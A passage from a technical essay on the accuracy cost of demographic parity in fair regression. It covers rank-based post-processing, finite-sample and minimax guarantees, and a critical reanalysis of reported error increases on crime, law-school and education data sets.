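| 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.46 |

The last column is 0.6 times A's value plus 0.4 times B's. Suppose the model predicts 2.7 for a new applicant from group B. Three of group B's five predictions are below that, so the applicant's estimated rank is three fifths. The third value is 3.0 in A and 2.6 in B, so the fair prediction is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 2.84. An applicant from group A with a prediction of 3.1 is also above three of that group's five predictions, and so also gets 2.84.

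The mapping is crude because there are so few files. Everyone in B with a prediction between 2.6 and 2.9 gets 2.84, while someone at 2.5 gets 2.58. With thousands of files, the steps between adjusted predictions become too small to matter.

The real algorithm randomly splits each group's files into two halves and uses one to find ranks and the other to look up values, whereas the table uses the same five files for both. It also adds a tiny random number to every prediction to break ties. After sorting the files once, it needs only a quick search for each new applicant. The college has to know each applicant's group.

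### What the observed rise contains

An analyst who trains a model $h$, makes it fair and compares the two MSEs sees a single number. Write $\hat g$ for the fair predictor that the algorithm produces. The noise is the same in both models and cancels, which leaves

$$\text{observed rise}=U(f^*)+\Big[\mathbb{E}(\hat g-f^*)^2-U(f^*)\Big]-\mathbb{E}(h-f^*)^2 .$$

The first term is the unavoidable cost. The bracket is the fair predictor's error beyond that cost. It comes from the base learner's mistakes, which carry over into $\hat g$, and from mistakes in estimating the group distributions. The last term is the base learner's own error, which was already in the unconstrained model.

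Suppose that the college's unconstrained MSE of 0.20 consists of 0.17 noise and 0.03 base-learner error, and that the mistakes simply add up:

| Source of error | Unconstrained model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Base learner | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Unavoidable cost of parity | 0 | 0.045 |
| Estimated group distributions | 0 | 0.005 |
| Total MSE | 0.200 | 0.250 |

The observed rise in prediction error is 0.05, of which 0.045 is unavoidable. The base learner's error cancels out of this difference because both models contain the same amount of it.

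The base learner's error doesn't always cancel out. In the earlier example with normal distributions, parity stretches the minority's predictions from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.175. If the base learner slightly overestimates a minority member's expected outcome, the stretching multiplies that error by 1.75 and its square by about 3.1. The majority's predictions shrink slightly, which multiplies its squared errors by 0.77. With a minority of 25% and equally large errors in both groups, the base learner's contribution to overall MSE rises by about a third.

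A weak base learner can also make the rise in error from imposing parity look smaller than it is. A model that predicts the population average for everyone already satisfies parity, so the observed rise is zero, however much the groups differ under $f^*$. Models that shrink their predictions towards the average have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Nobody can measure these parts directly on real data because $f^*$ is unknown, but adding data affects each part differently. More records without outcomes reduce the error in the group distributions, more records with outcomes reduce the base learner's error, and neither reduces $U(f^*)$.

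Chzhen and colleagues prove a bound with a matching structure. The average absolute difference between their predictor and the optimal fair one is at most a constant times the largest of three quantities, which reflect the base learner's error, the unknown distributions within the groups and the unknown group shares. The proof assumes that each group's predictions under $f^*$ have a density bounded above and away from zero. They acknowledge that real data may violate the lower bound on the density, but their experiments suggest the method does not depend on it.

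The part of the bound that comes from estimating the unknown distributions is $\sum_sp_s/\sqrt{N_s}$, where $N_s$ is the number of files from group $s$. If 5% of 14,000 files come from a minority, the minority's 700 files contribute 0.0019 to the sum and the majority's 13,300 contribute 0.0082. Without the weights $p_s$, the minority's term would be more than four times as large as the majority's. Estimation error, like the error that parity adds, can therefore fall mostly on the smaller group and barely raise the overall MSE.

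### How close to parity a finite sample comes

Estimated ranks also leave some disparity in place. Chzhen and colleagues prove two guarantees about it that hold for any base learner and any distribution of the data. Let $n$ be the number of files without outcomes from the smaller group. Once the college has drawn its files and fixed its predictor, the expected KS distance between two groups is at most

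$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{n+1}} .$$

The other guarantee first averages over every sample the college might have drawn, then compares the groups. The resulting gap is at most $2/(n+2)$, and it is zero if the groups have equally many files. This guarantee is much stronger, but it doesn't bound the gap for any single sample. One sample may place group B's ranks too high and another too low, and these errors cancel only in the average. A college that draws one sample and uses it for years has to rely on the weaker guarantee.

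| Files from the smaller group | Guarantee for one sample | Guarantee averaged over samples | Typical gap for one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.227 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

With 700 records in the smaller group, about as many as in a 70% training split of the crime data, the guarantee still allows selection rates to differ by 23 percentage points at some cut-off. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points requires about 14,400 records from the smaller group. With 35 or fewer, the bound is at least 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any gap.

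The last column gives the expected gap according to standard large-sample theory for ranks, which is near $1.7/\sqrt n$ when both groups have $n$ files. The proved bound is about three and a half times larger because it must hold for every distribution and every sample size.

Measuring the gap also adds noise. A 30% test split of the crime data contains roughly 291 communities from one group and 307 from the other. Even if a predictor satisfied parity exactly in the population, the KS distance on this test set would average about 0.07. Small differences in KS on data sets of this size therefore mean little unless the experimenters average over many splits.

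Chzhen and Schreuder modified the algorithm so that parity is exact when averaged over samples, even if the groups have different numbers of files. They replace the estimated rank with a random one. If three of five predictions are below the applicant's, the new rank is a random number between 3/6 and 4/6. In the table above, the group B applicant with a prediction of 2.7 would get 2.84 with probability 0.6 and 3.14 with probability 0.4. Averaged over both the random draw and the samples, the rank is exactly uniform in every group, but a particular sample still leaves a gap.

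A college that aims for partial parity faces the same uncertainty. Chzhen and Schreuder simulated a linear model with 10 features, five groups and 500 people, and sought predictors that kept at most a chosen fraction of the original unfairness. When they applied the formula for that fraction to the estimated coefficients, the predictor kept more unfairness than allowed in almost half of the runs, as one would expect, since an estimate is about as likely to err in one direction as in the other.

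Their remedy is to set a stricter target, and how much stricter depends on how large the unfairness is compared with the noise. Suppose the college wants to halve $U$. If the original unfairness is 25 times the noise variance, the corrected target is to keep 47% of it. If the unfairness is only a quarter of the noise variance, the target is 21%, which raises the error due to fairness from 9% to 29% of what full parity would add. In the simulations, the corrected procedure met its targets much more reliably, but its error was consistently higher.

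### The best rates that any algorithm can reach

Statisticians judge an algorithm by comparing its worst-case error over a class of problems with the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm could achieve. They call this smallest value the minimax error. Chzhen and Schreuder derived a lower bound of this kind for fair regression. For an algorithm that reliably reduces unfairness to a fraction $\alpha$ of its original value, the average squared distance from $f^*$ is, in the worst case, at least

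$$\max\big\{\delta_n,\ (1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,U(f^*)\big\},$$

where $\delta_n$ is the best rate for ordinary regression with $n$ records. More data shrinks the first term to zero but leaves the second as it is.

They also found an algorithm that matches the bound up to a constant factor for linear models in which the groups share slopes and differ only in intercepts. With $p$ features, $K$ groups and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the estimation term is about $\sigma^2(p+K)/n$. If the college has ten features, two groups, 1,000 records and a noise variance of 0.2, the term is 0.0024, far below the 0.045 that full parity requires. The two terms would be equal at around 50 records. These figures ignore the constants, which can be large. For problems this simple, estimation soon becomes a minor part of the added error as the number of records grows.

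Group sizes hardly affect the average error in this model. In the simulations, groups of 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250 people gave about the same average error as five groups of 100. A small group's intercept is harder to estimate, but the group also has less weight in the average, and the two effects cancel.

Fukuchi and Sakuma (2023), in *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, let each group have its own slopes and its own average features. In a salary model, for example, hourly pay and working hours could both differ by gender. They measure error as the squared distance from the best fair predictor, which excludes the unavoidable cost of parity. With $d$ features and $M$ groups, the minimax error is of order $dM/n$. For ten features and five groups, their model has 50 slopes to estimate, compared with ten slopes and five intercepts in the simpler model.

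Their result also includes a source of error that ordinary regression lacks. The optimal fair predictor rescales every group's slopes to the same overall size. If the features have little effect in one group, its slopes are small and hard to tell apart from noise, and rescaling magnifies the errors in estimating them. For two equally common groups whose slope vectors both have length 1, changing the lengths to 0.25 and 1.75 keeps the average at 1 but raises the relevant factor in the bound from 1 to about 8. Differences in the groups' average outcomes don't raise this factor, and Fukuchi and Sakuma conclude that correcting them takes no extra data, unlike correcting differences in spread.

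The theorem needs a sizeable minority, though. It requires at least 36 records per feature from the smallest group, or 360 for ten features.

Both results rely on linear models with normally distributed features. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) removes that restriction. It proves that the minimax error for fair regression is at least the minimax error for ordinary regression, and at most a constant times the sum of the ordinary regression error and the error in learning the maps that turn each group's predictions into fair ones.

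The lower bound holds because in some problems $f^*$ already satisfies parity, so finding the best fair predictor means finding $f^*$ itself. The upper bound is more useful. Each map takes one number and returns one number, so it is much easier to learn than a function of many features. By standard rates, the squared error for a function with two derivatives shrinks like $n^{-2/7}$ with ten inputs and like $n^{-4/5}$ with one. With 10,000 records these are 0.07 and 0.0006, ignoring constants. The regression error dominates, so combining an optimal ordinary learner with good post-processing gives the best possible rate for fair regression.

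This supports improving a college's ordinary model first and adding parity afterwards, under some conditions. The predictor has to satisfy parity only in the limit of infinite data. The maps must not stretch or compress any part of a distribution too strongly. The upper bound grows with the square of the largest stretching factor, the same effect that multiplied the minority's squared errors by 3.1 above. A further condition rules out distributions with a gap in the middle, such as those in the two-school example, where nobody has a prediction between 2.8 and 3.0.

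Fukuchi also estimates the maps differently from the 2020 algorithm, using an optimization that he says may be hard to carry out. He notes that the error bound of Chzhen and colleagues can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, whereas his own can if the maps are smooth. One bound uses absolute differences and the other squared differences, so the gap between them is less clear than these rates suggest. The 2020 algorithm, a simple rank-based method, may also perform better than its proven bound.

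A January 2026 framework by Feng and colleagues extends post-processing to losses other than squared error. It starts in the same way, by training a model for each group and converting its predictions to ranks within that group. It then pools the groups and fits a single non-decreasing function from ranks to recorded outcomes. This function gives people of equal rank the same prediction regardless of group, so parity holds except for errors in the ranks, and the fit needs no fairness constraint.

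Suppose the average recorded grades at five ranks are 2.2, 2.6, 2.9, 2.8 and 3.4. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their mean, 2.85, and keeps the rest. For squared error, the procedure estimates the same weighted average of the groups' values as the 2020 algorithm. For absolute error or the losses used in quantile regression, the best common value generally has no formula, but the same fitting step works.

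Using recorded outcomes also corrects for a base learner that predicts too high for a whole group. If it predicts 0.2 too high for everyone in group B, the ranks within B are still correct, but the 2020 algorithm averages B's inflated values into everyone's predictions. The newer algorithm removes the error by fitting the actual grades. Its second step therefore needs records with outcomes, which are usually scarcer than records without them.

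The proved rates are also slower. If the best common function has two bounded derivatives, a base learner with a root mean squared error of order 0.1 gives a guaranteed error of order $0.1^{5/7}$, or about 0.19, ignoring logarithms and constants. Fukuchi's theorem gives the stronger guarantee for squared error alone.

### From a single point to a curve

The original post-processor aims at exact parity and has no setting for partial parity. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it in 2020, saw this as a weakness. Penalties and reductions have an adjustable setting, so each produces a curve of accuracy against fairness, but the experiments compared only one point per method. One reviewer asked how anyone could know that no point on a competitor's curve was both fairer and more accurate. Another recommended acceptance but wanted a slack parameter so that the methods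 could be compared at the same level of parity.

Chzhen and Schreuder traced the curve by taking weighted averages of the original and fair predictions, which requires no retraining. They proved that these averages are optimal when $f^*$ is known, but for trained models they have only experiments. On the crime data, the weighted averages approximately kept the order of predictions within each group, even though the algorithm is partly random. The average prediction was also stable, with a standard deviation of at most 5% across 100 repetitions.

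Later methods offer other settings. Wang and colleagues set an absolute limit on the Wasserstein distance between groups' predictions. For three or more groups, they compute the answer numerically, alternating between a step that reduces error and a move to the nearest set of predictions that keeps every pair of groups within the limit. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires the groups' prediction distributions to match only on one side of a chosen value, with the same share of every group on that side. Finding the smallest rise in error is again a barycenter problem, but a more complicated one.

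The reviewer's question is still not fully answered, because the experiments measured fairness by the KS distance and the optimality proof is about $U$. In the four-applicant example, reaching a KS of 0.25 along the averaging curve added almost three times as much error as necessary. A method that targets KS directly, as the reduction does, could therefore have lower error than the averaged predictor at some tolerances.

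## Measured costs on crime, law-school and education records

Almost every measurement of the cost of parity uses one of a handful of data sets. Chzhen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on five:

| Records | Rows | Predicted outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crimes per 100,000 people, rescaled to 0–1 | Higher or lower share of Black residents |
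| Law School | 20,649 students | Grade average, rescaled to 0–1 | White, non-White |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY) | Not given | Grade average, rescaled to 0–1 | Race |
| Student Performance | 649 pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools | Final grade | Gender |
| University of Genoa | 5,000 students | Average grade after one semester | Gender |

The NLSY is a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of people's jobs and other life events. This test simulates a company that hires people without seeing their school marks. The Genoa records cover students who enrolled in 2017–18, with 35 attributes on ethnicity, gender, finances and earlier schooling. These records are private, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the comparison. Chzhen and colleagues give average outcomes by group only for the crime data (0.35 and 0.13).

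### Different data sets under the same name

The crime data describe communities rather than individuals, and combine the 1990 US census with law-enforcement records. The outcome counts murders, rapes, robberies and assaults. Parity here means that the distribution of predicted crime is the same for communities with many Black residents as for those with few.

Papers divide the communities in different ways. Chzhen and colleagues divide them by the share of Black residents, into groups of 970 and 1,024. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* also uses the share of Black residents but gets groups of 962 and 1,032. Agarwal and colleagues divide them by whether most residents are White, and Feng and colleagues use four groups based on the predominant race. Petrulionyte and colleagues treat a community's whole demographic profile as the protected attribute instead of dividing the communities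 into groups.

Berk and colleagues have only 227 communities in their smaller group, which makes the factor $p(1-p)$ in the minimum added error 0.10. The factor is 0.25 for two nearly equal groups, so the same distance between the groups would add 60% less error in Berk and colleagues' data.

A worse problem may be that the grouping is based on income instead of population shares. Berk and colleagues say that they compared the percentages of Black, White, Indian, Asian and Hispanic residents, and they name the fields they used, such as "blackPerCap" and "whitePerCap". According to the documentation of the UCI repository, which hosts the data, these fields hold per capita income by race, and the population shares are in other fields. If the code used the named fields, the 227 communities are ones where Black residents have relatively high incomes. According to the same documentation, the data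 also leave out communities, many of them in the Midwest, because of disputes over how some states counted rapes.

The law-school records come from a study of bar passage that the Law School Admission Council began in 1991. At least five versions are in use, including one in *FairReweighing* (2025), which studies a fairness criterion other than demographic parity.

| Paper | Students | Predicted outcome | Groups |
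|---|---|---|---|
| Chzhen and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues | 20,649 | Grade average, 0–1 | White, non-White |
| Generali Lince and colleagues | 20,649 | Standardized first-year grade average | White, non-White |
| *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* | 22,342 | Grade average, 0–1 | 20,641 White, 1,701 non-White |
| *FairReweighing* | 22,407 | Normalized first-year grade average | Race, gender |
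| Berk and colleagues | 27,478 | Passing the bar exam | Gender |
| Zhao | 1,823 | Undergraduate grade average | Gender |

Results on "law-school" data can therefore differ in the protected attribute, which may be race or gender, and in the outcome predicted, which may be grades before law school, grades during it or an exam after it. One weakness of the standardized first-year grade is that it compares students only with others at the same law school, so an average student at a very selective school gets the same score as an average student anywhere else. The records also cover only people who enrolled, so the training data include no rejected applicants, even though several papers use admissions to motivate the task.

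### Price-of-fairness ratios on six data sets

Berk and colleagues published the earliest of these comparisons in 2017. Besides the crime and law-school data, they used Adult (whether a person earns more than \$50,000), COMPAS (whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, commits a violent crime within two years), Default (whether a Taiwanese credit-card customer misses payments) and Sentencing (the length of a prison sentence). The crime and sentencing models are linear regressions. The other four predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and Berk and colleagues score those probabilities by squared error.

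As the constraint tightened, the "price of fairness", defined as the ratio of constrained to unconstrained MSE, rose only mildly on COMPAS and Sentencing but steadily on the crime and law-school data.

These ratios do not measure the cost of demographic parity, because the penalty compares people with similar outcomes. With $i$ running over one group and $j$ over the other, the group version is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{i,j}d(y_i,y_j)\,\big(g(x_i)-g(x_j)\big)\Big)^2 .$$

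The weight $d$ is largest when the two recorded outcomes are equal. For yes-or-no outcomes it is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so a model that predicts every outcome correctly has a penalty of zero however much the groups differ, even though parity would rule that model out. The penalty becomes a condition on the groups' average predictions, which is mean parity, only if $d$ is constant. A second version, for individual fairness, squares each difference before adding them up, so that favouring one person cannot offset penalizing another. This version usually raised prediction error more than the first.

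A low ratio can also mean that the unconstrained model predicted poorly. As the penalty weight grows, every model in the study converges to the best constant prediction, whose MSE is the variance of the outcome. The price of fairness can therefore never exceed that variance divided by the unconstrained MSE. This limit is 1.11 for a model that explains 10% of the variance and 2.5 for one that explains 60%. Violent reoffending is hard to predict, so the low ratio on COMPAS may show mainly that there was little accuracy to lose. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models do poorly on some of these data sets.

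Berk and colleagues also compared a single model for everyone with a separate model for each group. Separate models barely improved the trade-off on most data sets and sometimes made it worse, although in theory they can only help. The law-school data were an exception, with a significantly higher price of fairness for a single model under the group penalty. On Adult, a single model had a much lower price under the individual penalty. Berk and colleagues attribute the small gains to overfitting. Separate models have more coefficients, so cross-validation chose heavier regularization for them. I would be wary of reading this as evidence about aware and unaware predictors under demographic parity, since the penalty is so different.

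### Trade-off curves, and a law-school network

Agarwal and colleagues tested their reduction for demographic parity by training on half of each data set and testing on the other half, over a range of limits on the KS distance. On the law-school data, disparity fell a long way with little effect on the loss. The trade-off was larger on the crime data, and they suggest using it as a starting point for checking the quality of the data on the two racial groups. Their method matched or beat a linear model whose predictions have zero correlation with the protected attribute. They report the results as curves of loss against disparity, not as percentages. They did not use tree ensembles on the smaller data sets, including the crime data, because the ensembles overfitted heavily.

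Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS*, adapted the same set-up to mean parity, using all the crime data and 2,000 randomly chosen law-school records. They prove that keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of each group's gap in average predictions adds $(1-\alpha)^2$ times the error that full mean parity adds, the same square law as for W2. In their tests, most methods had almost the same MSE when the gap in averages was close to zero. One method, which uses non-convex optimization, had a higher MSE on the crime data when the constraint was loose.

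Zhao's experiment does give numbers. A small neural network predicts undergraduate grades, while a second network tries to tell men's records from women's using the first network's internal features. The penalty weight controls how strongly training removes whatever the second network can use. Zhao trained on 80% of the 1,823 records and repeated each run five times:

| Penalty weight | Error | KS distance |
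|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 ± 0.004 | 0.222 ± 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.030 ± 0.000 | 0.116 ± 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.034 ± 0.002 | 0.084 ± 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.035 ± 0.001 | 0.048 ± 0.059 |

The KS distance falls by 84% while the error rises by 3%, which makes parity look almost free. (Zhao defines error as a root mean square, but the values are so small for grade predictions that they are probably mean squares.)

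Using the model with no penalty as the baseline understates the rise in error, though, because a penalty weight of 1 gave a lower error than no penalty. Zhao suspects that the training method, which caps the size of the network's weights, reduced overfitting as a side effect. The error in the last row is 17% higher than 0.030, the lowest error in the table.

The final KS distance is also suspiciously low. In a test set of about 365 students, the distance between the two genders' predictions would be about 0.09 by chance, even if predictions were unrelated to gender. The average was 0.048, with a larger standard deviation, which suggests that in some runs the network predicted nearly the same grade for everybody. Near-identical predictions satisfy parity, and they add little error if the network could hardly predict grades anyway.

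Several recent papers use these records but do not measure how much parity raises MSE. Feng and colleagues predicted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of crime using pinball loss, which can weight overestimates and underestimates differently. Over 100 random splits, their method had a lower loss than an earlier fair method for percentiles and kept the KS distance low. They credit this partly to fitting one common function for all groups, since a separate function for a small group can be unstable. *FairReweighing* aims at separation, which requires predictions to be unrelated to the group among cases with the same outcome. A perfect predictor satisfies separation but violates parity whenever the groups' outcomes differ, so the errors reported in *FairReweighing* do not show how much parity would raise error.

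### The full grid

Chzhen and colleagues report MSE and KS distance for every combination of five data sets and three base learners. The learners are ridge regression, kernel ridge regression (which can fit curved relationships) and random forests of 1,000 trees. They trained on 70% of the records, tested on the other 30%, and averaged over 30 random splits. "After" refers to their post-processing by rank:

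| Records | Base learner | MSE before | MSE after | Rise | KS before | KS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Ridge | 0.033 | 0.041 | 24% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Crime | Kernel ridge | 0.024 | 0.034 | 42% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Crime | Random forest | 0.020 | 0.033 | 65% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law School | Ridge | 0.107 | 0.141 | 32% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Law School | Kernel ridge | 0.040 | 0.056 | 40% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
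| Law School | Random forest | 0.046 | 0.064 | 39% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| NLSY | Ridge | 0.153 | 0.203 | 33% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| NLSY | Kernel ridge | 0.061 | 0.081 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| NLSY | Random forest | 0.055 | 0.070 | 27% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Students | Ridge | 4.77 | 5.62 | 18% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Students | Kernel ridge | 3.85 | 4.46 | 16% | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Students | Random forest | 3.59 | 4.18 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
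| Genoa | Ridge | 2.24 | 2.98 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Genoa | Kernel ridge | 1.43 | 1.71 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Genoa | Random forest | 1.31 | 1.49 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With random forests, parity raised the MSE by 65% on the crime data, 39% on Law School, 27% on the NLSY, 16% on the Portuguese pupil data and 14% on the Genoa data. The standard deviation of each MSE across splits is about a tenth of its value, so the last two increases are too close to rank reliably.

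Chzhen and colleagues chose settings in two steps. They kept every setting with an MSE within 10% of the best, then picked the one with the lowest KS distance. The MSEs in the table can therefore be somewhat higher than the learner's best.

Other fair methods applied to the same forests added less error in most cases. These include the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues and "fair forests", which changes how the trees choose their splits.

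| Records | Reduction: rise | KS | Fair forests: rise | KS | Post-processing: rise | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 45% | 0.13 | 50% | 0.21 | 65% | 0.08 |
| Law School | 9% | 0.04 | 26% | 0.06 | 39% | 0.02 |
| NLSY | 18% | 0.07 | 20% | 0.08 | 27% | 0.03 |
| Students | 8% | 0.07 | 19% | 0.09 | 16% | 0.02 |
| Genoa | 7% | 0.02 | 5% | 0.02 | 14% | 0.01 |

Some of the difference in error comes from getting closer to parity. Under the square law, closing the last tenth of the gap accounts for 19% of the total rise in error. But at Genoa the reduction's KS distance was only 0.01 higher than post-processing's, and its error rose half as much. Chzhen and colleagues say their method's MSE is 1% to 30% higher than that of the most accurate fair competitor, but the smallest difference in their own grid is about 8%.

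The KS distances after adjustment need some caution, because chance alone produces a gap. For test groups of $n_A$ and $n_B$ people it averages about

$$0.87\sqrt{\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}} .$$

On the crime data, chance alone would produce a KS distance of 0.07, which is consistent with the reported 0.08 to 0.12. A 30% test set of the Portuguese pupils has only 195 people, so chance would produce at least 0.12, yet the values reported for the grid are 0.02 to 0.04. The figures for Genoa and Law School are also below what chance would produce. The cause is probably the way the KS distance was calculated, not a property of one algorithm, because the reduction and the fair forests also fall below 0.12 on the pupils. The MSEs do not depend on that calculation.

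### Why the starting KS distance does not predict the rise

The forests started with a KS distance of 0.45 on both the crime data and the Portuguese pupil data, but the MSE rose by 65% on the crime data and 16% on the pupil data. On the NLSY, the starting distance was higher, at 0.55, and the MSE rose by 27%.

A simple model accounts for this. Suppose that both groups' predictions are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their averages differ by $d$ standard deviations. The KS distance then depends only on $d$, and a distance of 0.45 means that $d$ is 1.20. The percentage rise from parity is

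$$p(1-p)\,d^2\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{MSE}} .$$

The last factor is the variance of the predictions divided by the remaining MSE, so it is large when the outcome is easy to predict. With equally sized groups and a KS distance of 0.45, a model that explains 64% of the variance has a factor of 1.8, and its MSE rises by about 64%. If the model explains 32%, the factor is 0.47 and the MSE rises by 17%. These increases are close to the figures for crime and for the pupils, respectively.

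The formula can also be run backwards, to find how widely the predictions would have to be spread for parity to explain the whole observed rise. The following figures assume groups of equal size, which makes the required spread as small as possible:

| Records | KS before | Rise in MSE | Spread needed ($\sigma$) | Root MSE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.45 | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| NLSY | 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
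| Students | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Genoa | 0.10 | 0.18 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Law School | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

The first three rows are plausible. For Genoa, the forest would have to explain about 90% of the variation in first-semester grades, which is hard to believe. For Law School, the calculation gives a standard deviation above 0.5, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. Real predictions are not exactly normal, but results this far off suggest that most of the measured rise on those two data sets has another source.

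### Crime: close to the theoretical minimum

In the crime data, the gap between the groups' average crime rates implies, without any assumption about shape, that demographic parity raises the true regression function's prediction error by at least about 0.012. For comparison, the error of random forests rose by 0.013.

The agreement is partly luck. Because the averages are rounded to two decimals, the minimum could be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.013, and the MSEs have standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.003. The minimum also leaves out differences in spread and shape. Even so, it seems safe to say that even a better algorithm could not have reached parity without most of the 65% rise.

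The error of kernel ridge regression rose by 0.010 and that of ridge regression by 0.008, both less than the minimum. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to the regression function and not to a trained model. Both models had larger errors than the forest before the adjustment, and larger or nearly equal errors after it. The reduction's error rose by 0.009, also less than the minimum, but the reduction did not reach full parity. Under the square law, leaving 14% of the gap in place is enough to reduce an increase of 0.012 to 0.009.

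The percentage rise in error depends heavily on the starting model. In the test by Generali Lince and colleagues on the crime data, the mean squared error of linear regression that could use the protected attribute rose by 64%, from about 0.022 without the parity constraint to about 0.036 with it. In the grid, the error of ridge regression rose by 24%, from 0.033 to 0.041. The errors under parity are fairly close, even though the two papers group the communities differently, and most of the disagreement comes from the grid's higher error without the constraint.

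An increase in error from failed optimization can also look like an effect of parity. Generali Lince and colleagues tested FRAPPÉ, a competing method based on gradient descent. As they tightened the constraint, its MSE rose, but it never reached parity.

### Law School: a rise too large for the gap

If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, the KS distance puts a ceiling on the cost of parity. No gap between matching ranks can exceed 1, so each squared gap is at most the gap itself. The average gap equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, which is at most the KS distance. Therefore $W_2^2\le\mathrm{KS}$, and the smallest average squared change that achieves parity is at most

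$$p(1-p)\times\mathrm{KS} .$$

On Law School, ridge regression started with a KS distance of 0.15, and its error rose by 0.034. In the version of the data used by *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, 7.6% of students are non-White. If the share is similar in the 20,649 records, the ceiling on the rise is 0.011, about a third of the observed value. Under the same assumption, the ceiling is 0.006 for kernel ridge regression, where the observed rise was 0.016, and 0.008 for random forests, where it was 0.018. With equal groups, the ceiling for ridge regression would be 0.0375, slightly above the observed rise.

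Real predictions should not come near the ceiling. To reach it with a KS distance of 0.15, a model would have to predict the lowest possible grade for 15% of one group and the highest possible grade for the corresponding 15% of the other.

Neither the scale of the grades nor errors in the starting KS distances can explain why MSE rose by 32% for ridge regression in the grid but by only 3% in Generali Lince and colleagues' test. That test used the same number of records, the same division by race and a linear model that could use the protected attribute. If the grades actually ran from −1 to 1, all the ceilings would be four times as high and the observed rises would fit. The starting KS distances may also be too low, given the problem with the distances after adjustment. But a percentage rise in MSE does not depend on the scale of the grades or on the KS distance. Part of the difference could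 come from the outcome, since Chzhen and colleagues do not say which grade average they predicted. Generali Lince and colleagues also left 11% of the original W2 in place, but by the square law full parity would only have brought their 3% rise to about 4%.

Sampling error is too small to explain the rest. A training set of 14,454 students would contain about 1,100 from the minority, and the algorithm uses half of them to learn the minority's distribution. Even if predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, estimating that distribution from 550 students would give an average squared error of only about 0.0003.

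The method of choosing settings could matter more. If it raised the fair model's error by the full 10% and left the unconstrained model's error unchanged, it would explain 0.013 of ridge regression's 0.034 increase. The program may also have used the wrong group weights. If it weighted both groups equally, the fair predictions would sit halfway between the groups instead of close to the White majority, and the increase in error would be 3.6 times as large, or 11% instead of 3%. Adding a 10% loss from the choice of settings brings the increase to about 22%, still short of 32%.

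The remaining possible explanation is poor calibration. The ceiling applies to the change in the predictions, and the MSE can rise by more if the model's errors are correlated with that change. For ridge regression, the correlation would have to be about 0.35. An ordinary least-squares model with an intercept and a group variable should have almost none, because its errors average zero in each group and are uncorrelated with its predictions. A heavily regularized model could have more. Ridge regression's unconstrained MSE was 0.107, more than twice that of the other two learners, which suggests a bad fit. But the other two had even larger percentage rises despite fitting much better, so poor calibration is at best part of the explanation.

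The reduction's result supports the same conclusion. On the same forests, it reached a KS distance of 0.04 and raised error by 9%. Closing the rest of that gap would require an average squared change in the predictions of at most 0.003, yet the post-processed forest had an MSE 0.014 higher than the reduction's. For the law-school records, 3% to 9% is therefore a more believable estimate of how much near-parity raises error than the 32% to 40% in the grid. Chzhen and colleagues released their code, and rerunning it to print the group shares, the weights and the range of the predictions would probably show where the extra error came from.

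## Whether stronger base learners reduce the cost

A college that replaces a linear model with a random forest will usually predict grades more accurately. Whether parity also harms accuracy less with the forest depends on whether the college measures the error that remains under parity, the error that parity adds, or that increase as a percentage of the forest's error without parity. The results of Chzhen and colleagues for ridge regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests differ between these measures.

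### Ridge regression, kernel ridge and forests

| Records | Rise in MSE, ridge | Rise, kernel ridge | Rise, forest | MSE of forest with parity | MSE of ridge without parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Law School | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.107 |
| NLSY | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| Students | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 4.18 | 4.77 |
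| Genoa | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.49 | 2.24 |

Stronger learners lower the error that remains under parity. Under parity, the forest's MSE was below ridge regression's on all five data sets, by 20% on crime and 66% on the NLSY. Kernel ridge regression was more accurate than the forest on Law School, both with and without parity. On every data set, the three learners ranked in the same order before and after the parity adjustment.

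The forest with parity matched or beat ridge regression without it, though the evidence is weak for the Portuguese pupils, where the difference of 0.59 is not much larger than the standard deviation of either MSE. An institution that now uses a linear model could therefore switch to a forest, impose parity and lose no accuracy. The forest would still predict more accurately without parity.

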